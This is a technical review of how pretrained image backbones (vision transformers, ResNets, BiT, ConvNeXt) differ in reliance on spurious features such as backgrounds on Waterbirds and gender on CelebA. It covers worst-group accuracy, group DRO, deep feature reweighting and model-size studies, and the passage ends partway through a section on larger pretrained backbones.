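# How the choice of pretrained backbone affects reliance on spurious features in downstream classifiers

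## Background: pretrained backbones, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as waterbird or landbird. Engineers usually build one by taking a backbone, a large neural network already trained on other pictures, and adding a small final layer, the head, for the task at hand. The backbone turns a picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the head turns that vector into a class. This takes less data and computing time than training a classifier from scratch, but it also means that the head can draw on whatever cues the backbone learned in its earlier training. If most waterbirds in the training pictures float on water, a classifier can score well by detecting water, but it then fails on a duck in a wood.

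Backbones differ in how easily they lead to such failures. It is hard to establish whether the pretraining images, training objective, architecture or size accounts for the difference, partly because downloadable backbones tend to differ in several of these at once.

### From backbone to classifier

A classifier computes h(e(x)), where x is the picture, e the backbone and h the head. The head is usually linear, which means that for each class it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. The classifier then predicts the class with the highest sum. A linear head sets how much each feature counts, but it cannot add information that the features lack.

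A linear probe takes the least compute to train, because the backbone is frozen and only the head is trained on data from the new task (the downstream data). Fine-tuning trains the backbone and head together, so the features also change. Zero-shot classification skips downstream training, but it needs a backbone trained on pictures and text together, such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP includes a second network that turns text into vectors, and training moved each picture's vector closer to its caption's. To classify a picture, a user writes a description of each class ("a photo of a waterbird"), and the program uses the text vectors as the head, picking the description whose vector is closest to the picture's.

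For much of the 2010s, most people used as their backbone a convolutional network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Such a network scans a picture with small filters. Now there are also vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. Backbones can be trained with labels, with captions, or with no labels at all (self-supervised learning), and their training data ranges from the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k to billions of captioned web pictures. Public libraries hold hundreds of ready-made backbones.

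*Battle of the Backbones*, by Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, compared public backbones over more than 1,500 training runs on classification, object detection, image retrieval and out-of-distribution images. To combine results across tasks, they expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that task's mean. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with supervised training on ImageNet-21k, ranked first, followed by the transformer SwinV2-Base and then a CLIP vision transformer. Backbones that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

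The ranking is useful for choosing which backbone to download, but it is a poor guide to why some backbones perform better. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the lead of label-trained backbones mainly to their larger training sets. Among backbones pretrained on similar amounts of data, the self-supervised and caption-trained ones did better at classification and retrieval. The way of attaching the head also mattered, since vision transformers gained more from fine-tuning than convolutional networks did. The study did not examine bias, and its accuracy scores don't show how biased the backbones are, because a classifier can have excellent average accuracy and still fail badly on one kind of picture.

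### Spurious features, groups and the worst-group score

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the background in a photo when the label is the type of bird. A core feature, such as the bird itself, does determine the label. Researchers group the images by label and spurious feature value, so two types of bird and two types of background give four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land.

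Ordinary training pays no attention to groups. It goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier is on one example. A group that makes up one per cent of the data supplies one per cent of the terms in this sum, so ERM tends to keep a cue that works on nearly all the other examples, even if it fails on that group.

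To expose the damage, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, and most others in the field report worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest test accuracy over all groups. For a classifier f and a set of groups G:

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in G}\Pr\left[f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\right]$$

The standard test bed is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from CUB, a dataset of birds labelled by species, with a pixel-level outline of each bird. They classed seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and every other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background from Places, a dataset of scene photographs. Water backgrounds show an ocean or natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf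 forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land.

Unlike the training set, the test set has half of each type of bird on each background. Sagawa and colleagues split it evenly because a 5% share would have left too few pictures to measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so that the average reflects the skewed group proportions the classifier was trained on.

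The example below shows how much the two numbers can differ. The training counts are real and come from Izmailov and colleagues, but the classifier and its accuracies are made up.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% | 72.2 points |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 75% | 2.9 points |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% | 0.7 points |
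| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% | 20.9 points |

The weighted average is 96.7%. The WGA is 60%, on a task where tossing a coin gives 50%. If the classifier got every single waterbird on land wrong, its WGA would drop to zero and its average would still be 96.0%. (Readers who check the counts elsewhere may find the same four numbers attached to the wrong groups. The 95% rule settles it: 56 is 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds, and 184 is 5% of the 3,682 landbirds.)

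The invented figures are realistic. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common convolutional backbone, using ERM and ordinary settings, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. It made no errors on the training images in any group, so training accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The other usual benchmark comes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify whether a person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and 1,387 show blond men, so 94% of the blond images show women. Roughly three quarters of the women are not blond, so being female is only weak evidence of blond hair. But only about 2% of the men are blond, which makes being male very strong evidence against blond hair and blond men the worst group. The same ERM recipe that scored 60.0% on Waterbirds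 scored 94.8% on average on CelebA and 41.1% on the worst group.

CelebA has the advantage of using real photographs, but this also makes results on it harder to interpret. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that groups in real data can also differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong. Low accuracy on blond men may therefore reflect more than the classifier's dependence on gender.

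### Missing information or a badly weighted head

WGA can be low because the feature vector doesn't contain the core information, in which case no head can recover it. It can also be low because the head gives that information too little weight compared with the background, even though the vector contains it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether classifiers that rely on the background have also learned to recognize the bird. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the same kind of birds against plain grey. With the usual 95% match between bird and background, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey. When they trained a classifier with no mismatched birds, so that background predicted the label perfectly, its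 WGA was 38.4% on ordinary pictures but 94% on grey. A classifier trained only on grey pictures reached 95.5%. The networks therefore had the information about the bird, but the background outweighed it in ordinary pictures. Because the networks started from ImageNet weights, the test does not show how much of their skill with birds predates training on Waterbirds.

A network can also lose information that the classifier needs. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half (the spurious feature) and a harder image in the bottom half (the core feature). When the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit matched the label in every training image, they could no longer decode the core feature from the network with high accuracy. They could when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images. *Not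 Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) describes a milder problem, in which networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, so the head can't use them even though earlier layers still contain them. Using features from all layers improved WGA on several benchmarks.

### Group DRO and deep feature reweighting

Two correction methods come up constantly in comparisons of backbones. The older one, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), changes the goal of training. It replaces the average loss in ERM with the average loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

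$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group, raises that group's weight exponentially with the loss on the example, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network on that example with a step proportional to the group's weight, so groups with persistently large losses have more influence on training.

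A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves group DRO with no worse-off group to improve. With ordinary settings, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large network weights, which stopped the network from memorizing the training images. This raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 37.8% and 21.3% for ERM with the same penalty. An adjustment for small groups, which overfit more, brought group DRO to 90.5% on Waterbirds. The method also needs a group label for every training image, which is hard to obtain outside a benchmark.

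Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the backbone fixed and replaces the head. Most later work uses the following version.

1. Train backbone and head with plain ERM on the skewed training data.
2. Throw the head away.
3. From held-out data with group labels, keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each of the others. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so this gives 532.
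4. Pass these images through the frozen backbone and store their feature vectors.
5. Fit a new linear head to the vectors by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune.
6. Repeat the fit on ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

In the balanced sample the background no longer predicts the bird, so the new head gains nothing by using it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that repairing ERM-trained networks with DFR often brings them level with group DRO, but DFR is just as useful for measurement. Researchers report base WGA, the score before the head is replaced, and DFR WGA, the score after, and a backbone can rank well on one and poorly on the other. If DFR WGA is high and base WGA is low, the old head caused the low score. If both are low, the last layer probably either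 lacks the core information or holds it in a form that a linear head cannot read. DFR WGA is therefore the better guide to what a backbone contains, while base WGA is the better guide to the accuracy a user gets without taking precautions.

### What a classifier can inherit

People often say that a classifier inherits bias from its backbone, which can mean two things. The pretrained features may already carry a bias that appears in the new task even though nothing in the new data supports it. Or the features may only make some cue easy to use, so that the classifier learns a bias in the new data faster.

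Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a pretrained model's bias can survive fine-tuning. They explained this first with a linear model, in which each training step changes the weights only along directions that occur in the new data, so any dependence on a direction absent from those data remains. They then tested real networks. ImageNet classifiers associate round yellow shapes with the class "tennis ball", while CIFAR-10, a small dataset of animals and vehicles, has no tennis balls. When they fine-tuned ImageNet backbones on CIFAR-10, pasting a yellow circle onto the test pictures skewed the predictions. The circle had no such effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

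Even balanced downstream data may not remove a bias learned in pretraining. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues used a backbone pretrained on faces that over-represented old men and young women. They froze the backbone and trained a new head on equal numbers of men and women, young and old, but the classifier was still biased towards predicting "old" for men.

Such biases can be invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that backbones encode traces of the camera and of JPEG compression, because images in some classes tend to come from similar cameras or processing. Backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k, where compression and class are more strongly linked, were more sensitive to these traces than backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The two datasets also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Stojnić and colleagues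 got better evidence by recompressing ImageNet-1k so that JPEG settings matched the class to a chosen degree. The closer the match, the more compression interfered with recognizing the object.

The other meaning, a head start for a bias in the new data, depends on how prominent a cue is in the feature vector. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Take a linear head that separates the training examples using the smallest possible weights, which is where logistic regression ends up as its penalty shrinks to nothing. Suppose the features vary by an amount λ_k (their variance) along direction k, and let v_k be how much the head uses that direction, after adjusting for its scale. The head then minimizes

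$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

subject to getting every training example right by a fixed margin. High-variance directions are cheap. If the values of a background cue spread five times as widely as those of the bird, its variance is 25 times as large, and using it costs the head a twenty-fifth as much. In a simulation with exactly that ratio and a cue that matched the label 90% of the time, the ordinary head relied on the cue and used random noise to memorize the exceptions. Rescaling the features to equal variance beforehand (whitening) gave nearly perfect WGA, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. None of this requires the backbone to associate water with birds. It only has to represent water loudly. Whether a particular backbone does so is a separate question, and Holstege and colleagues take the general tendency from earlier work.

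Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, show when a backbone's prior learning of a spurious feature affects the fine-tuned classifier. They trained one backbone to recognize gender and three others to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images for 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the gap in false positives between women and men. The gender backbone produced a larger gap than any of the others for four attributes, including eye bags and blond hair, but did not increase bias for the remaining seven. The increase was greater when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and harder to recognize than gender. The difference between backbones disappeared with more fine-tuning data, at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags.

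A low WGA on Waterbirds does not distinguish between these two kinds of inheritance, because the training data contain the same bias that the test measures. But if the pattern that Wang and Russakovsky found for gender also holds for backgrounds, the choice of backbone should matter more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, and the background matches the bird type in 95% of them, while CelebA has more than thirty times as many images.

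## Fine-tuning comparisons of vision transformers and convolutional networks

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found that vision transformers relied on the background less than convolutional networks did, but only when the backbone had been pretrained on enough images. There was good reason to expect transformers to do badly on a dataset like Waterbirds. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame. A transformer has to learn both from data, so it may overfit more easily, and a network that overfits 4,795 pictures of birds can easily come to rely on the background. Later researchers have disputed that transformers rely less on the background, and have sometimes overlooked the condition about pretraining.

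### Twelve backbones on Waterbirds

Ghosal and colleagues used six architectures: three sizes of vision transformer and three convolutional networks from the Big Transfer (BiT) family, which are variants of ResNet. For each architecture, they downloaded one backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and one pretrained on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million by their count), then fine-tuned all twelve on Waterbirds with ERM. The transformers are called ViT if pretrained on ImageNet-21k and DeiT if pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The BiT networks are labeled M for ImageNet-21k and S for ImageNet-1k, and these letters do not indicate network size.

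| Architecture | Parameters | WGA after ImageNet-1k | WGA after ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base (DeiT-B/16, ViT-B/16) | 86.1M | 44.6% | 89.3% | 44.7 |
| Transformer, small (DeiT-S/16, ViT-S/16) | 21.8M | 46.7% | 85.5% | 38.8 |
| Transformer, tiny (DeiT-Ti/16, ViT-Ti/16) | 5.6M | 41.8% | 71.7% | 29.9 |
| BiT R50x3 (BiT-S, BiT-M) | 211M | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 |
| BiT R101x1 (BiT-S, BiT-M) | 42.5M | 64.9% | 77.5% | 12.6 |
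| BiT R50x1 (BiT-S, BiT-M) | 23.5M | 63.5% | 75.1% | 11.6 |

After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the two larger transformers beat every convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 leads BiT-M-R50x3 by 8.8 points with less than half the parameters. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the convolutional networks do better, and the weakest BiT beats the strongest DeiT by 13.6 points. All three DeiTs score below chance on their worst group.

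The small transformer and BiT R50x1 are nearly the same size, so they are the best pair for separating the effects of architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k adds 25 points on average across the two architectures. Using a transformer instead of a convolutional network lowers the result by only 3 points on average across the two pretraining sets, because two large differences cancel: the transformer is 16.8 points behind after ImageNet-1k and 10.4 ahead after ImageNet-21k. Architecture clearly matters here, but the direction of its effect depends on the pretraining set. The two factors look more even for a user who has already settled on BiT R50x1, since the larger pretraining set would add 11.6 points and then switching to a transformer would add another 10.4.

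The large gains in the transformer rows probably overstate the effect of the pretraining set, because DeiT and ViT also differ in the data augmentation (random changes to the training images) used in pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues list no such difference for BiT, so the gains of 12 to 20 points in the BiT rows are the safer estimate. Even those gains may be partly due to overlap in subject matter. ImageNet-21k's classes include many of the bird types in Waterbirds, as Izmailov and colleagues point out, so a backbone pretrained on it has already been trained to distinguish them.

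### The gray-hair task on CelebA

Knowledge of birds does not help on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and most of the benefit of ImageNet-21k disappears there. It raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 6.0 points for the base transformer, 4.4 for the small one and 1.5 for the largest BiT. The other three backbones did slightly worse after ImageNet-21k than after ImageNet-1k, including the smallest BiT, which fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. Whether the tiny ViT did worse depends on which reported figure is correct, since the appendix gives 84.6% and the main text 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The ranking of the architectures still reverses with the pretraining set, but by smaller margins. The small transformer leads BiT R50x1 by 3.8 points after ImageNet-21k and trails it by 3.8 after ImageNet-1k.

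The twelve CelebA scores span about ten points, while the Waterbirds scores span 47 points. This fits the expectation, drawn from Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, that the backbone should matter more on Waterbirds. The support is weak, though, because Ghosal and colleagues chose an easier CelebA task than most.

Their classifiers had to recognize gray hair, not blond hair. Of the 4,010 gray-haired people in the training set, 3,208 (80%) are men. In the usual task, 94% of the blond people are women, so gender is a stronger cue. The 94.1% that ViT-B/16 reached on gray hair is therefore not comparable with the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 on blond hair. The two are easy to confuse because the gray-hair result is cited under the dataset's name. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) lists the same 89.3% and 94.1% as its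 ERM baselines for ViT-B/16 and labels the second task simply "CelebA".

### Changing only the background

WGA is an indirect measure of reliance on the background, since a group can also score badly because its birds are hard to recognize. Ghosal and colleagues therefore cut out each bird and pasted it onto both a water and a land background. If x and x̄ are the two pictures and y is the correct label, their consistency measure is

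$$\text{consistency}=\Pr\left[f(\bar x)=f(x)\mid f(x)=y\right]$$

The metric measures how many of the birds that the classifier gets right on one background it still gets right on the other. The images in each pair differ only in their background, so any change in the prediction must come from the background. This makes the metric better evidence of reliance on a spurious feature than worst-group accuracy (WGA).

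The better architecture again depends on the pretraining dataset. After ImageNet-1k, the BiTs score between 77.8% and 80.8% and the DeiTs between 71.1% and 74.3%. After ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 scores highest at 93.9%, but BiT-M-R50x3 is only one point behind, and the tiny ViT (77.6%) is far below every BiT. ViT-B/16's 8.8-point lead in WGA may therefore partly reflect better recognition of birds, and the background may influence the two classifiers to a similar degree.

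There are two reasons to be cautious about the one-point gap. The measure averages over all birds, and more than three quarters of them are landbirds, so errors on waterbirds on land barely affect it. The test also has 11,788 pairs, the size of the entire CUB collection. The classifiers must therefore have already seen about 40% of the birds in fine-tuning, which inflates all their scores.

In another test, Ghosal and colleagues showed the classifiers landscapes without birds and checked whether a confidence score could tell these apart from real bird pictures. They report the chance that the score ranks a random bird picture and a random landscape correctly, which is 50% for guessing. ViT-B/16 reached 91.0% and BiT-M-R50x3 only 59.0%. But the tiny ViT also beat every BiT (71.6% against 63.4% at best), even though its predictions depend on the background far more than theirs do, so the test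 measures something other than reliance on the background.

### The attention explanation

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' success to global attention. In every layer, a vision transformer updates each patch's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for all patches in the picture (here 576). These weights are the attention. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time.

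They offer two pieces of evidence, both from ViT-B/16. First, they multiplied the attention weights across layers to find which patches most influenced the others. In the example pictures, these patches were on the beak, claws and feathers, even for a waterbird on land. Second, they blocked attention between distant patches in the fine-tuned network at test time, but let the class token (the summary vector passed to the classification head) attend to the whole picture. Worst-group accuracy and consistency fell further as the limit tightened. With a limit of two patches, the classifier got every picture in the smallest group wrong.

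The damaged network does seem to have relied on the background, because its consistency across backgrounds fell. A classifier that called every bird a landbird would also get every waterbird on land wrong, but its predictions would be perfectly consistent. The experiment cannot show that global attention makes transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Fine-tuning had adapted ViT-B/16 to unrestricted attention, and most networks get worse when a part they were trained to use is disabled. The bigger problem for that claim is that DeiT-B/16 has the same global attention but a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%.

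In a different experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed waterbirds on land from the fine-tuning data, a few at a time, and compared ViT-S/16 with BiT-M-R50x1. Both got worse, but BiT declined faster and was close to random once 90% of the group was gone, leaving five or six images. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, the transformer therefore learned more from a few counterexamples, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to its architecture or its pretraining.

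### The case against a transformer advantage

The twelve backbones did not get the same fine-tuning. The transformers trained for 1,000 steps (2,000 for ViT-B/16) at a learning rate of 0.03, while the BiTs trained for 500 steps at 0.003. With 512 images per step, the transformers made roughly 107 passes through the Waterbirds training set (214 for ViT-B/16), and the BiTs made 53. Training length can matter particularly for the rare groups. When Ghosal and colleagues tracked ViT-S/16 during fine-tuning, its average test accuracy levelled off after about 30 passes, but its accuracy on the minority examples kept rising until about 50. Although the two families were not tuned equally, longer training might not have helped the BiTs much, because they stopped at around that point and the ones pretrained on ImageNet-21k already classified every training image correctly.

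Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k) and then on ImageNet-1k, and it reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 88.9% on Waterbirds. ViT-B/16 reached 89.3%, with a standard deviation of almost two points over three runs, so the two are effectively tied. The comparison is not matched, because ConvNeXt Large has more than twice as many parameters, but it shows that a network can do this well without attention. It also suggests that BiT was simply a dated convolutional baseline.

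Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. They used the same default settings for every model and acknowledge that these were poor for some of the ViTs, so better tuning might have improved the transformers' results. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), which audited already trained ImageNet classifiers, also found no easily observable trend by architecture.

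*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) examines how easily an attacker can work out whether a given picture was in a classifier's training set, and whether the architecture makes a difference. It includes a comparison of eight backbones on Waterbirds. All eight had between 20 and 30 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Each got the same search over four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large network weights). The scores are averages over 16 runs.

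| Convolutional | WGA | Transformer | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.4% | Hiera-T | 43.6% |
| BiT-S | 42.4% | ViT-S | 43.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7% | DeiT3-S | 51.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 51.9% | Swin-T | 52.1% |

The best network of each kind scored about 52%, and scores vary much more within each kind than between the two. Zhang and colleagues tested four of the eight networks on CelebA, and all four scored between 42.7% and 44.8%. The same four span almost 18 points on Waterbirds. This contrast is stronger evidence than the gray-hair results that the backbone matters less on CelebA.

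Zhang and colleagues conclude that the original comparison was unfair for two reasons. DeiT's pretraining used an elaborate recipe of augmentation and regularization that BiT's did not. Their own search also found a worst-group accuracy for DeiT-S 4.7 points higher than the published figure, which makes them doubt the original protocol.

Neither reason is very convincing. The elaborate recipe should have helped DeiT, but DeiT lost to BiT in the original study, so the recipe cannot have created a transformer advantage there. The 4.7 points come from DeiT III, a later version with a new pretraining recipe, which is labeled "DeiT-S" in the new study. More importantly, Ghosal and colleagues claimed an advantage for transformers only after large-scale pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested no backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so their experiment refutes a broader claim than the one Ghosal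 and colleagues made.

The two studies disagree mainly about models pretrained on ImageNet-1k. In the older study, BiT R50x1 beat the small DeiT by 16.8 points. In the newer one, DeiT III beat a BiT of the same size by 9.1 points. The newer DeiT recipe could explain part of this, and so could the newer study's fine-tuning. Its privacy attack requires many classifiers, each trained on a random half of the data, which contained only 2,397 pictures, 28 of them waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues also stopped training before the classifiers could fit every picture. In their main ERM experiment on Waterbirds, ResNet50 classified only half of its worst group correctly even on the training data. This is why its worst-group test accuracy is 34.4%, while Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from the same architecture with all the data. The ranking could well be different with full-length training.

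Two comparisons in the table are more informative than the overall comparison between transformers and convolutional networks. ViT-S and DeiT3-S share an architecture but differ in their pretraining recipe, and DeiT3-S, which has the newer recipe, scored 7.8 points higher. Swin-T limits attention to small windows of patches, yet it beat ViT-S, which has global attention, by 8.4 points. Their pretraining recipes also differ, but the result is some evidence against the view that global attention is the key to robustness to spurious features.

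*Spawrious* (2023) comes closer to testing the original claim because it includes a transformer with large-scale pretraining. The benchmark consists of generated pictures of dogs, with each breed tied to certain backgrounds in training and to different ones in the test. ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-22k did so much worse than ResNet18 and ResNet50 that the main experiments leave it out. One possible reason is that ImageNet-1k already includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so pretraining on the larger set may help less with dogs than with water birds. This is a guess, since the comparison covers only one transformer on one benchmark.

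There is also some evidence that pretraining changes how an architecture handles a spurious feature internally. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traced which layers encode the feature. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, fine-tuned transformers tended to encode it in later layers than transformers trained from scratch, while convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. The study did not connect this to worst-group accuracy (WGA), but the result is consistent with the ranking of the two architectures depending on pretraining.

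Even with the backbone fixed, ordinary fine-tuning choices can change worst-group accuracy (WGA) by as much as the disputed gaps between vision transformers and convolutional networks. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, and compared ways of balancing the two classes that don't need group labels. On Waterbirds, the best method discarded landbirds until there were two for every waterbird, then sampled both classes equally often. It reached a WGA of 81.1%, 16 points above the best ImageNet-1k backbone tested by Ghosal and colleagues and slightly above their best BiT pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

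Discarding landbirds until the classes were equal in size lowered worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds, because it left only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, the same method gave the highest WGA, 74.1%, because it kept all 1,387 blond men and increased their share of the data. Sampling blond people more often instead made WGA collapse as training went on, probably because the network trained on the same few blond men so many times that it memorized them. LaBonte and colleagues found that the balancing method even affects whether a larger backbone has a higher WGA than a smaller one.

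## Experiments that vary model size before training on biased data

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that larger models could do much worse on the worst-performing group even as their average accuracy rose. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger models did no harm and sometimes helped, and they advised anyone without group labels to use a larger pretrained model. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different training losses and only the second varied the size of a pretrained backbone.

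### Larger models under a reweighted loss

Sagawa and colleagues got their main result with a reweighted loss. It divides the loss on each example by p̂_g, the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group g:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rw}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Every group then has the same total influence, so on Waterbirds each training image of a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each image of a landbird on land.

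The CelebA models were small convolutional networks (ResNet-10) trained from scratch. Their width setting, which controls the number of filters per layer, ranged from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models all used the same frozen, pretrained ResNet-18. A random matrix turned its feature vector into new features, and logistic regression classified those. Only the number of new features varied, from 1 to 10,000. Neither experiment, then, varied the size of a pretrained backbone.

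The table converts their error rates to WGA.

| Task | Best small model, reweighted | Models that fit all training images, reweighted | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% (width 1) | below 40% | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% (90 features) | 57.6% at best | about 56% |

With reweighting, the small models misclassified some training images (12.4% of the worst group on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds). The large models misclassified none, but did far worse on new images from the same groups. Without reweighting (ERM), worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Reweighting improved it a great deal for the small models, but barely or not at all for the large ones.

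### Memorizing the exceptions

A model large enough to fit every training image can do so in more than one way. It can classify images by background and use accidental details to memorize the few birds that appear against an atypical one, or it can classify images by the bird and memorize those in which the bird is hard to recognize. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training leads to whichever solution requires less memorization.

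They proved this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of pure noise features. With enough noise features, the noise in one training example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so the model can correct its answer on one example without affecting the rest. Each correction makes the weights larger, and training favours small weights. Some model that ignores the core feature fits all the data with weights w_spu, while every model that ignores the spurious feature needs weights w_core, where

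$$\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here n_min is the number of exceptions, n the number of training examples, σ² the strength of the noise features, and the γs are positive constants. The penalty for using the spurious feature grows only with the number of exceptions, while the penalty for using a noisy core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. The theorem covers an extreme case, in which at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the spurious feature is nearly free of noise. In that case, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without the noise features, a reweighted model can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

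The same analysis explains why reweighting stops working once a linear model can fit every example. The smallest weights that fit every example by a fixed margin depend on where the examples lie, not on how much each one counts in the loss, so the reweighted model and the ERM model are identical.

In simulations with 3,000 examples, large models did worse than small ones only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature. With groups of equal size, large models did best. This suggested the crude remedy of discarding data until every group is as small as the smallest. Only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds remain after this step, but larger models then did better both on the worst group and on average. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, ten points above the best small network trained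 on the full dataset, with almost the same average accuracy.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that poor worst-group performance can be due to the final layer alone. They trained large models with ERM and then either retrained the final layer, much as DFR does, or set a separate decision threshold for each value of the spurious feature. With such corrections, a larger model can perform better on its worst group than a smaller one. So even where increasing model size hurts worst-group performance, the larger network may have learned good features.

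Theory offers no general rule about size. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reports that plain linear models got worse on the minority group as they grew, at least when the data contained little noise. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) note that the effect of size is less well understood under ERM than under reweighting. In their linear regression model, a penalty on large weights makes the model rely more on the spurious feature, and the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in the range where a stronger penalty still increases that reliance. Sagawa and colleagues saw the opposite in large reweighted models, where a strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy, so results evidently don't carry over between ERM and reweighting.

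### Larger pretrained backbones under ERM

Pham and colleagues used plain ERM because group labels are often unavailable. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, several depths of VGG (an older convolutional design), narrower and wider versions of ResNet-18 and MobileNet, and the language model BERT at various depths and widths. They also trained ResNets and BERTs from random weights.

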